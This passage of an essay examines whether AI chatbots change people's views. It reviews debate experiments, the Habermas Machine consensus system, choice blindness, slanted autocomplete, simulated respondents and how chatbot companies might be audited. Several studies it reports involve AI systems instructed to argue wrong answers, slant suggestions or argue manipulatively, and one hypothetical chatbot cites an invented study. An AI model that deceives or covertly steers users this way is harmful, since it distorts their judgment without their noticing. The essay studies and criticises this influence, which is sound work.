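The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An honest debater should gain from telling the truth because it leaves the opponent with no winning reply. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. If a debater gives a false total for the primes below a million and then has to give a total for each half of that range, at least one of those must also be false, or they won't add up to the first. The opponent picks out a false one, and they divide that half again. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check for herself. A debater who gave the true total can't be caught this way.

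Few political arguments divide so neatly, and Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to show whether the game would work with human judges. But their vacation example is closer to the voter's situation than their example about primes. The best destination depends on the judge's own preferences, so if the debate works, she ends up with the place she would choose if she knew everything relevant, which is roughly the reflection baseline.

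### What human judges came to believe

Most experiments have used questions with known answers, because the judges' answers are then easy to score. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked human judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which had the full text, argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and software marked the quotes that really appeared in it. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

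The 21 judges, all trained and screened, chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with one adviser and 60% with no help. In an earlier study, people who could read the stories scored 89%, so debate almost made up for not having the text. But the judges knew nothing about the stories beforehand, so they had no opinions to give up. The marked quotes also mattered, because without them the debater with the wrong answer could have invented a plot that supported it.

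In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. They recruited 68 judges in the United States, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus and half of whom were sceptical of it. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They gave an answer, spent about 11 minutes questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, and then answered again.

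In the newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants first said what they believed about a scientific or technical development, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it paid for research into them and gave up. Next, 92 people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and 80 questioned a single adviser, and then everyone chose again.

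| Share of correct answers, before and after | One AI adviser | Two AI debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all judges | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Judges with mainstream views | 63.4% → 56.0% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Judges with sceptical views | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, all judges | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Judges who began with the correct general belief | 60.4% → 58.3% | 61.7% → 70.2% |
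| Judges who began with the wrong general belief | 37.5% → 34.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |

In both studies, debate moved people with opposite starting beliefs towards the correct answers. On COVID-19, each group gained about seven points. On science and technology, those who began with the wrong general belief gained more, so the gap between the groups shrank from 42 points to 26. That group had more room to improve, though, and was still right less than half the time after the debate. Neither group's gain was statistically significant by itself.

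A single adviser also changed many people's minds, but roughly as often for the worse as for the better. When judges in the COVID-19 study started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% were still right at the end. In Carro and colleagues' study, people's confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale after they talked to one adviser, but they did not become more accurate.

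These results are good evidence that people judge facts better after hearing two AI systems argue than after hearing one, at least when the single adviser is as likely to be wrong as right. Real chatbots are usually right about facts like these, so the experiments probably exaggerate how much more debate would help in everyday use. In the science and technology study, the debate group happened to start ten points lower than the adviser group, so part of its gain may be a return to a more typical score. Neither of the last two studies had a group that answered twice with no AI in between.

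### Being right, agreeing with others and reaching one's own view

Scores like these measure whether people reached the correct answer, not whether they agree with one another or whether each person reached the view she would have reached unaided.

People can become more accurate without agreeing more. Before the debates about science and technology, 41.3% of judges were right. If all the questions were equally hard, two judges picked at random would have given the same answer to a question about 52% of the time, because either both were right or both were wrong:

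> 0.413² + 0.587² ≈ 0.52

Afterwards 57.6% were right, and the same calculation gives 51% agreement, so accuracy rose by 16 points while agreement stayed about the same. This is only a rough estimate because the real questions varied in difficulty, but it shows why accuracy can rise without people converging.

People can also agree more without becoming more accurate. Carro and colleagues had some judges discuss the question together for a few minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A majority vote among three judges who hadn't spoken to each other worked at least as well.

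Whether debate brings people to the view they would have reached unaided depends on the baseline. A debate that corrects someone about supersonic aircraft moves her away from what she would have thought if left alone, but probably towards what she would have concluded after looking into it. The sceptical judges in the COVID-19 study are harder to classify, because with a free month some might have read the journal articles and others websites that confirmed what they already thought.

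A researcher could test this by randomly assigning some sceptics to watch a debate and others to read the source material with ample time and no AI. If the two groups gave similar answers, the debate would be leading people like them to roughly the views they would reach by reading on their own. The researcher could also give the debate group the sources afterwards and see how many changed their minds again, although the debate might affect how they read them.

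Khan and colleagues' study comes closest to comparing judges' conclusions with those people reach unaided. It used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous, so its answer key also records what people conclude when they have the source and plenty of time. Judges scored 88% with debate, which means they usually reached the same conclusion as those readers.

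But choosing the questions this way removed all those that careful readers disagree about. On the remaining questions, a judge who gets the right answer will also agree with other careful readers and reach the view she would have reached by reading the story herself. These three outcomes no longer coincide on questions like the minimum wage, where well-informed people still disagree. An experiment on that subject would need to compare the distribution of answers in the two groups, because there is no single answer to score people against.

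### The Habermas Machine

Another way to use AI is to have it look for a position that a divided group can accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system for this called the *Habermas Machine*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works like this:

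1. Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses the predictions to hold a simulated election.
3. The members rank the best drafts, and each privately writes a criticism of the winner.
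4. The system uses the criticisms to produce new drafts, and the members vote again.

To compare this with human mediation, the researchers had one person in each of 75 groups write the statement, with a bonus for each one the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were trained volunteers who couldn't revise their drafts, so the comparison doesn't show how the machine would do against a professional with more time.

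For the convergence standard, it matters more what happened to people's own opinions. Members rated their positions on each question before and after the session, and Tessler and colleagues calculated how united each group was:

> group agreement = the difference between the share who agree and the share who disagree

A group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points, and an evenly split group scores 0. Groups became more united after using the machine, but not after members exchanged opinions without it.

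Tessler and colleagues got the same results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of people in the United Kingdom. They also found that separate groups tended to move in a similar direction on controversial questions, and that bias in the AI didn't explain this. This is some of the better evidence that people who deliberate separately can end up closer to the same view. It would be stronger if the groups had used different mediators, because they all read statements from the same system.

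The measure of agreement also doesn't show why a group became more united. If three members support a proposal and two oppose it, the score is 20 points. If one opponent switches sides, it rises to 60, whether she was persuaded by a good argument or got tired of being outnumbered. Support for the majority position increased overall. The machine's revised statements gave real weight to minority criticisms, but a minority can see its concerns in the text and still give way to the majority.

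### Agreeing on reasons or on wording

Some group statements can win broad support without changing anyone's mind. "Low-paid workers deserve a rise, and the law should allow for differences between regions" might appeal to both the voter at 3 and a neighbour at 8. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the machine looks for "common ground" in the linguistic sense, meaning propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs. That may be all a committee needs to make a decision, but by itself it isn't evidence that its members have reached the same view.

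The Habermas Machine found wording that people could agree on, and their ratings of their own positions also shifted. The reason for the shift is less clear. The machine may have explained other members' reasons more clearly than those members had. Or people may have read a fluent statement in the group's name and concluded that this was what reasonable people thought. Landes and colleagues' participants shifted about as much in response to a bare recommendation as to one with good reasons, so the second explanation is plausible here too.

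One way to find out whether people have absorbed the reasons for a view is to ask them about a different question to which the same reasons apply. Carro and colleagues had some of their judges read a debate about one claim and then judge another claim on the same subject. About 51% had been right about the original claim before the debate, and 58% were right about the new one. The researchers take this to suggest that the benefit carried over, but with 89 people the difference could easily be chance. The same test would suit the Habermas Machine. If a group has come to support votes for 16-year-olds because of an argument about taxation without representation, its members should also become more sympathetic to votes for foreign residents who pay tax, a change that shouldn't occur if they have only accepted a form of words.

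Critics of the machine have mostly objected to its aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself didn't want deliberation organised around consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work things out together. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of what to optimise implies a view of what deliberation is for. A system that rewarded people for understanding their opponents would produce different statements. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion. The machine's users write to it privately, so members of the same group never speak to each other.

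There is also the practical objection that, according to *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), the machine doesn't inform its participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. If everyone in the group believes that hardly anybody earns less than $20 an hour, they may well agree on a statement based on that belief.

Tessler and colleagues replicated their main results with new questions and new participants, but *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well language models help people deliberate. Participants may also be unrepresentative. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. Volunteers may therefore reach agreement partly because the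 people most likely to resist the AI's suggestions chose not to take part.

### Order, skill and shared mistakes

The way a debate is arranged can affect what people conclude, even though debate is meant to protect them from one-sided persuasion. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. People picked the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing that person spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The study used only four stories and never changed the speaking order in each, so some of the difference may come from two of the cases being easier. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* instead reports an advantage for the debater who speaks second. The safest precaution is to have both sides write at the same time and show the two arguments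 in different orders to different people, as Carro and colleagues did.

Verdicts also depend on how skilfully the debaters argue. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments in a more manipulative style without changing the underlying evidence. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. In Khan and colleagues' study, the most common reason judges got the answer wrong after a debate was that the debater with the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotes.

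Two equally skilled debaters are less of a worry. When Khan and colleagues made both debaters more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate, whereas making a single adviser more persuasive made them less accurate. But even two copies of the same model may not argue equally well for both sides. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models persuade better when they defend positions that match their prior beliefs. On a factual question this may help the judge, since a good model's beliefs are mostly true. In a debate about the minimum wage, it could make one side consistently a little more convincing, even though the debate looks fair.

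Two copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. If the model's figure for low earners in the voter's state is three years out of date, the supporter will cite it and the opponent won't object. The voter may then trust the figure more than if a single chatbot had given it, since two opponents seem to agree on it. Debaters from different companies, or with access to different sources, would catch more of these errors, but not the ones they all share.

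### Questions with no answer key

Experiments with an answer key can't show how debate affects opinions that depend on values, such as how the voter weighs a carer's rent against a café owner's livelihood. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits that a question can't be settled and gives good reasons why. In the voter's case, an honest debater might tell her that the choice depends on what she cares about. In the later experiments, people had to choose between two answers, so a debater couldn't win by saying this.

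Irving and colleagues also suggested a check that needs no answer key: asking the judge for her opinion after each statement. If her opinion settles as the debate goes on, further argument would probably make little difference. The result then wouldn't depend on when the debate stopped, though she might still have reached a different view unaided. If her rating keeps swinging between 7 after each of the supporter's statements and 2 after each of the opponent's, her final view depends on who speaks last.

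## Can anyone know what a particular person would have thought?

Suppose the voter's opinion settles and she leaves the debate at 7. To apply the convergence standard, someone has to work out where she would be if she had gone for a walk instead. She can't do both, so nobody can observe both her Y(1) and her Y(0). Statisticians call this the *fundamental problem of causal inference*.

Researchers usually get around this problem by studying many people. If they randomly assign people to talk to the AI or join a control group, the two groups will be alike apart from chance differences. The control group's opinions then show what the AI group as a whole would have thought without the AI. This gives the average of Y(1) − Y(0) and the spread of opinion with and without the AI, but not the Y(0) of any particular person who talked to the AI.

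*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website that tests a new design. Half of the users shown the old design click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The result would be the same if the new design affected nobody or if it stopped everyone who would have clicked from clicking and made everyone else click.

### Between 10% and 90%

Suppose that after an experiment, 50% of the control group and 60% of the AI group support a $20 minimum wage, and that the groups are so large that chance doesn't matter. How many people's views did the AI change? Everyone belongs to one of four types:

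| Type of person | Share | If the AI changed as few as possible | If it changed as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports it with or without the AI | a | 50% | 10% |
| Supports it only with the AI | b | 10% | 50% |
| Supports it only without the AI | c | 0% | 40% |
| Opposes it with or without the AI | d | 40% | 0% |
| **View changed by the AI** | b + c | **10%** | **90%** |

The experiment gives two facts about these shares. Supporters in the AI group are types a and b, so a + b = 60%. Supporters in the control group are types a and c, so a + c = 50%. Subtracting one from the other gives b − c = 10%, and therefore

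> share changed = b + c = 10% + 2c

The share is lowest, at 10%, when c is zero. It is highest when c is as large as possible. Everyone of type c opposes the policy after talking to the AI, and only 40% of the AI group oppose it, so c can't exceed 40%. When c is 40%, the share is 10% + 80% = 90%.

A bigger experiment wouldn't narrow the range, because the example already ignores chance variation. Narrowing it would take more information about the people or an assumption about how they respond.

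A common assumption is that nobody moves against the AI's direction, which would make c zero and the answer exactly 10%. In partial support, *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) cites research suggesting that different types of people usually move the same way when they see persuasive evidence. But this doesn't establish that nobody moves the other way, because a group's average can rise while some of its members move down. The assumption also makes sense only if the AI has a direction, as a chatbot instructed to argue for the minimum wage does. A chatbot that answers whatever people ask may tell a café owner about job losses and a carer about rents, and so move them in opposite directions.

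Kallus's method divides people by what researchers already know about them. Suppose half the sample are Democrats, whose support is 80% without the AI and 95% with it, and half are Republicans, whose support is 20% without it and 25% with it. The overall figures are still 50% and 60%. At most 5% of Democrats can have turned against the policy, since only 5% oppose it after talking to the AI. At most 20% of Republicans can have turned against it, since only 20% would have supported it without the AI. The AI therefore changed the views of 15% to 25% of Democrats and 5% to 45% of Republicans, or 10% to 35% of everyone. This range is much narrower than the overall figures alone allow, but researchers still can't tell which people changed their views.

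### Asking her

Pollsters often ask voters whether a piece of news has changed their minds, and the answers can be very strange. Before a 2017 Senate election in Alabama, 29% of voters in one poll said that allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate made them more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock think that such people are mostly saying that they support the candidate anyway.

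Researchers tested two ways of asking people how information had affected their views. They used ten pieces of political information and randomised experiments that measured the average effect of each on Democrats and on Republicans, giving 20 comparisons. When people were asked whether the information made them more or less supportive, their answers pointed in the wrong direction in 12 of the 20. Other people gave their opinion and then imagined how they would have answered in the other condition. For those who had seen the information, this meant guessing what they would have thought without it. Answers given this way pointed in the wrong direction in only 3 of the 20.

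The second question is far better, but people still made large mistakes with it. When told that a Republican state legislator had been accused of sexual misconduct, Republicans guessed that the news had lowered their support for him by about one point on a seven-point scale. The experiment showed a drop of two points. Graham and Coppock note that the method measures what people believe about the effect, not the effect itself. The method could also get a group's average right while getting every member of the group wrong.

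In DeliberationBench, 44% of participants said a conversation had changed their views. They were answering something closer to the first kind of question, so that figure is probably weak evidence of how many participants' views changed.

People can also lose track of what they used to think. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, surveyed Swedish voters during a general election on issues that divided the left and right coalitions. The researchers then used sleight of hand to change some of the answers to ones from the opposite camp, and asked the voters to explain them. The voters noticed no more than 22% of the changes. When they missed a change, they explained an opinion they had never given. This failure to notice is known as *choice blindness*.

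In a 2018 article, Thomas Strandberg and several of the same researchers reported that people corrected only about half of the altered answers. A week later, their attitudes were still shifted toward the false answers, especially if they had argued for them. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants later tried to recall their original answers. When they had missed an alteration, their memory was shifted toward the altered answer 68% of the time. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests that this happens because people treat their supposed answers as evidence of what they think and work out the reasons from there.

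Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran a version in Argentina, reported in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. Unlike in Sweden, they found no change in how people intended to vote. People were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. Some trace of the old opinion seems to survive in a form that people can't report when asked.

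### Influence that people don't notice

AI can have a similar effect without any sleight of hand. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had a writing assistant that the researchers had instructed to favour one side when suggesting how to continue their sentences. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

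Few people noticed the slant. Independent raters judged that 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported its assigned side, but only 10% of people whose view the suggestions favoured, and 30% of people whose view they opposed, thought them unbalanced. Between a fifth and a third said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

Those last figures are hard to interpret because, by the same arithmetic as before, the favourable assistant could have changed anywhere from 10% to 80% of people's answers on whether social media is good. If the true share is 10%, people may overestimate the AI's influence on them, and if it is 80%, they badly underestimate it. Their failure to notice the slant is firmer evidence, because anyone can compare what they said about the suggestions with the suggestions themselves.

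At the end, the researchers also asked people what they had believed before they started writing. The two assistants had also shifted these recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation. A person who tries to recall her unaided view may therefore give an answer the AI has influenced.

A larger study by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, published in March 2026, tested the same idea with more than 2,500 people and questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people with a biased assistant ended almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, even when they accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of those who had the AI's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Neither warning people about the bias before the task nor telling them about it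 afterwards reduced the effect, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

So the voter may sincerely say that the chatbot had nothing to do with her 7. Her word is some evidence, but it isn't enough to show that she would have reached it unaided.

### Asking her beforehand

It seems better to record her opinion before she talks to the chatbot. But the difference between the two answers contains two things:

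> Y(1) − before = [Y(1) − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − before]

The first bracket is the AI's effect. The second is what would have changed anyway, including variation in how people answer surveys. The comparison is accurate only if the second bracket is zero.

Over half an hour, we can nearly know what a particular person would have thought. Graham and Coppock point out that nobody can observe what would have happened to a surviving skydiver without the parachute, but everyone can make a good guess. Similarly, if a voter rated her view at 3 at seven o'clock and only a chatbot could have changed it by half past, her rating would almost certainly have stayed near 3 without the chatbot.

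An invented example shows how much this helps and how soon it stops helping. Everyone in the example opposed the $20 minimum wage before the experiment.

| When researchers ask again | Control group now in support | AI group now in support | Share whose view the AI changed | Supporters in the AI group who would otherwise oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour later | 2% | 22% | 20–24% | 91–100% |
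| Six months later | 30% | 50% | 20–80% | 40–100% |

The AI's average effect is 20 points both times. After half an hour, there is at least a 91% chance that the AI made the difference for any given supporter in the AI group. After six months, many people would have reached the view anyway, and that chance could be as low as 40%. A defender of the standard usually needs the later comparison, because the defence of an honest chatbot was that people would eventually have reached the same view.

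Jakesch and colleagues chose not to record opinions beforehand because they worried that people who had just stated a position would feel committed to it. The voter who writes down a 3 may then defend it, in which case the survey has changed both Y(1) and Y(0).

### Building a copy of her

If the voter can't say what she would have thought, perhaps a simulation can. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives, and then had language models answer questions as those people. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* described the original result, in which simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. A revised version from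 November 2026 gives these figures for the same survey:

| What the simulation had to go on | Answers it got right |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other surveys | 69.3% |
| The interview and the surveys | 72.8% |
| A model further trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| *The person herself, two weeks apart* | *79.5%* |

The best simulations are close to as accurate as they can be, given that people don't always answer the same question the same way twice, but they still aren't accurate enough to judge a particular conversation. Suppose a simulated voter opposes a policy and the real voter supports it after using a chatbot. The simulation that uses both interview and survey data is wrong about 27% of the time even when no chatbot is involved, so the mismatch may have nothing to do with the AI.

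Other teams' results are less encouraging. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes simulations built from more than 500 answers per person. They were right 71.7% of the time but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects researchers tested. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that such simulations captured how individuals think only slightly better than simulations given no information about the person. The simulated answers also varied less than real people's.

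All these scores mostly measure whether a simulation can predict what someone thinks now. To find the voter's Y(0) next spring, it would have to predict how her views would change. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this over a much shorter period in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Each person read three Reddit comments on each subject and answered again. The researchers then had six language models predict each person's second answer.

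When the models were given a person's first answer, five of the six showed no clear bias in either direction, but their average errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. They predicted changes of opinion too often and made them too small. Real people mostly kept their first answer and occasionally changed it by a lot. The models were also no better than chance at predicting which comments a person would find convincing. When they had to infer the first answer from someone's demographics and personality, all six failed to predict the second.

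Pohl and colleagues warn that errors will build up if a simulation uses its own output as the starting point for the next step. Simulating half a year of a voter's life would take many such steps.

Simulated people may also respond to influence differently from real people. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) reports that they yield to other people's opinions more easily than humans do. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared how realistic simulated individuals' answers were with how accurately the same simulations predicted an intervention's effects, and found that realistic answers did not guarantee correct predictions.

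*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) explains an assumption, from a 2025 paper by Perkowski, under which a biased simulation still gives the right average effect. Roughly, the bias has to be the same with and without the treatment. If the voter's true views are 3 without the chatbot and 7 with it, a simulation that predicts 4 and 8 gets both views wrong but the difference right. If it overestimates the effect of arguments and predicts 4 and 10, the difference is wrong too. The errors also cancel only if both numbers come from the simulation, so an investigator who compares the voter's real 7 with the simulated 4 will underestimate the chatbot's effect by a point.

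In principle, researchers could check such a simulation reasonably well with a randomized trial. They could recruit volunteers, randomly assign half of them to go without AI for six months, and have the simulation predict in advance what each of those people will think at the end. Comparing the predictions with those people's actual views would give an error rate. The researchers could then use the simulation on the other half and report that error rate with its guesses. Until somebody does this, a simulated Y(0) is an untested hypothesis about the voter, whether it comes from the learned user models in recommender research or from the simulated users that Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to use for screening.

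### When everyone she might ask uses AI

That experiment would be difficult to run now and will get harder. The voter could promise to avoid chatbots, but her sister might use one to draft a message about low pay, her union to write its newsletter, and her local paper to summarise the dispute. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people now write with AI, that such writing is already common in politics, law, academia and industry, and that it changes how readers perceive the writers' opinions. So someone who never opens a chatbot may still get a distorted idea of what her neighbours think.

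Even the notation Y(0) and Y(1) assumes that each person has just two possible views, one without a chatbot and one with it. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) explains that this holds only if one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome and the treatment has no hidden versions. Chatbots break both conditions. A person's view without a chatbot depends on who else has one, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days, so there are many possible Y(1)s.

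Suppose she would be at 7 if she and everyone around her used chatbots, at 6 if only the others did, and at 3 if nobody did. An experiment that assigns individuals at random can reveal the difference between 7 and 6, but not between 7 and 3, because its control group still lives among people who use chatbots. Researchers could assign whole towns instead, but people in both sets of towns would read the same websites. They could also compare today's opinions with those from before chatbots, but much else has changed since then. Survey data are also becoming less reliable because, as Pohl and colleagues note, some responses that researchers take to be human come partly or wholly from language models.

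Other influences raise the same problem. Nobody knows what voters would think without newspapers, and few people worry about it. But the test's comparison with "no AI" gradually becomes a comparison with everyone else's AI, which is still useful for judging one company's product against the others.

### Who has to prove what

When nobody can establish Y(0), whoever has to prove it will usually lose.

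Suppose a voter who complains that a chatbot changed her mind has to prove it. She may not have noticed the influence, and her memory of her earlier view may have changed too. Even a good experiment might not settle the question. If 50% of the control group and 60% of the AI group supported a policy, anywhere from 17% to 83% of the supporters in the AI group could have opposed it without the AI. A court therefore couldn't tell whether the chatbot had more likely than not changed her view.

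If the company has to prove that she would have reached 7 anyway, it also has no way to know what she would have thought. As under the no-AI baseline, it would be safest if its chatbot told people nothing new. Showing an average effect of zero wouldn't clear the company because, as Kallus points out, a change with no average effect may still have harmed many people.

There is still a good case for having the company do most of the work, because it has the transcripts and the users, and it can randomly assign different versions of its chatbot. An auditor needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift in support from 50% to 51%. Few universities could pay for that, but a popular chatbot has that many users within hours. Naaman told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to flip an election, so even a one-point shift is worth detecting.

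One objection is that nobody asks newspapers or tutors to account for every opinion they change. A duty to explain differences would also fall most heavily on companies whose chatbots told people the most, and small developers might not be able to afford the studies. Companies could also choose questions on which their products look harmless. These are good reasons to have somebody else choose the questions and to make the duty depend on the number of users, but they don't justify leaving the matter to voters, who are least able to find out.

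An auditor can do this kind of audit without knowing anyone's personal Y(0). Comparing two versions of the same product also removes the need for a world without AI. For the restaurant chain, the auditor could compare a chatbot that always begins with the employers' side with one that picks the first side at random. If the first leaves users half a point lower, the chain's choice of order caused the difference, and the auditor can reasonably ask the chain to justify it. The chain may have a good reason, so the auditor has to read the conversations before objecting.

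An individual complaint can rest on the conversation alone. If the voter's transcript contains the invented study, she has shown that the chatbot deceived her, whatever she would otherwise have thought. She can't show how much difference the deception made, which may matter if she wants compensation.

The averages in an audit can hide opposite changes, as they did for Ruth, Sam, Tom and Vera. Auditors could reduce the problem by recording opinions beforehand, reporting results for many kinds of user, and publishing the range as well as the average.
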